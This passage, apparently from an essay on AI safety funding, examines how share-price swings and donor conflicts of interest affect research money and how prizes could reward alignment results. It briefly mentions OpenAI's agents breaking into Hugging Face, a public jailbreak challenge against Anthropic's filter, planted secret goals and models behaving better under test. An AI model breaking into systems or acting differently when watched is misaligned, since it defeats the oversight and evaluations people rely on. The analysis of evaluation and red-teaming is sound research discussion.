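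This money would be least dependable when safety research most needed it. Between November 19 and 23, a fall in Anthropic's share price from about $95 to $87.64 cut the value of its fund, staff pledges and matching gifts by $12 billion, about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A serious accident could lower the price much further just as the need for research became obvious. Safety problems can also delay the money meant for solving them. Portside's *How Tech Billionaires Are Disrupting Biomedical Science* (2026) reports that OpenAI has put off its own share sale until 2027 amid renewed worries about safety. Donors could reduce the risk of a price fall by selling shares early and buying other investments, as WARF's trustees did with the vitamin D royalties.

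### The conflict of interest

Selling would also help with a harder problem. These donors lose money if research shows that their developer's models are unsafe. If a study found a fault that delayed a major release and lowered OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $8 billion, more than 60 times the amount of its first resilience grants. Both large holders can also gain extra shares when their companies do well. OpenAI's foundation gets more if the company reaches a certain valuation, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to its fund for every 50% rise in value.

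The people in charge are also close to the companies. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the Foundation's resilience programme, and Anthropic wholly owns its fund. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was just "a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Founders can also keep influence after giving shares away. Anthropic's founders control half the votes on most matters through a separate company, and each can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in that company, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

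Older donors face this problem too. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of Coefficient Giving's work, invested early in Anthropic, although he and Cari Tuna moved that stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI now depends on what AI companies are worth. For example, Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

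The research will not necessarily be biased, and a donor with a large stake in an AI company has a good reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin it. The greater risk is in which projects get funded. A donor may pay for better monitoring but never fund a group that wants to show a product should not be on sale. Developers' shareholders could deal with this by giving the money to an independent body for ten years at a time, keeping no power to take it back and no seat on the body's grant committee.

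### Recognising a successful result

Whoever pays for results has to know one when they see it. Grants avoid part of this difficulty by paying for effort, but grantmakers also need to learn which projects worked. With the pneumococcal vaccine, a trial could count infections. For alignment, only some results are as easy to check:

- **Attacks.** An attempt to get past a safeguard either works or it doesn't. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new filter against dangerous questions about chemical weapons. Four people got through all eight levels, and the company paid them $55,000 in total.
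- **Planted faults.** When researchers have given a model a secret goal, as in Anthropic's auditing experiment, the judge knows the right answer.
- **Savings.** If a method halves the computing cost of monitoring with no loss of accuracy on known cases, the developer can measure it.
- **Proofs.** A computer can check a mathematical proof about an algorithm, although people still have to decide whether the theorem describes anything that matters in a real model.

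Two of these, attacks and planted faults, involve finding something wrong. Showing that nothing is wrong takes much more evidence. If a model shows no deception in 3,000 independent tests, a judge can be 95% confident that it deceives in fewer than one case in 1,000. To be as confident that the rate is below one in a million, the judge would need 3 million tests without a failure. These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave better when it recognises a test.

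A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Judges can test research on supervising systems far more capable than people only with stand-ins, such as weak models supervising stronger ones. A prize or certificate for that work would reward success on the stand-in, so grants are still the better way to fund it.

An outside judge also can't test a method properly without seeing the model and how the developer uses it. The four groups that now assess OpenAI's models from inside the company come closest to this. OpenAI gives them a secure workspace on its premises and has procedures for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. Groups like these could judge prizes if the sponsor paid them and the developer couldn't stop them from publishing.

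A sponsor could also spread the payment over time. Half of the $25 million prize might go to the winner as soon as the method passed its tests. The sponsor would hold the other half for three years, then pay it to the winner unless someone else had broken the method and claimed it. The delay would make the prize worth about $3 million less to investors, even if they were sure the method would survive, so the sponsor would have to offer more. But the $12.5 million held back would give other researchers a reason to look for flaws in the method.
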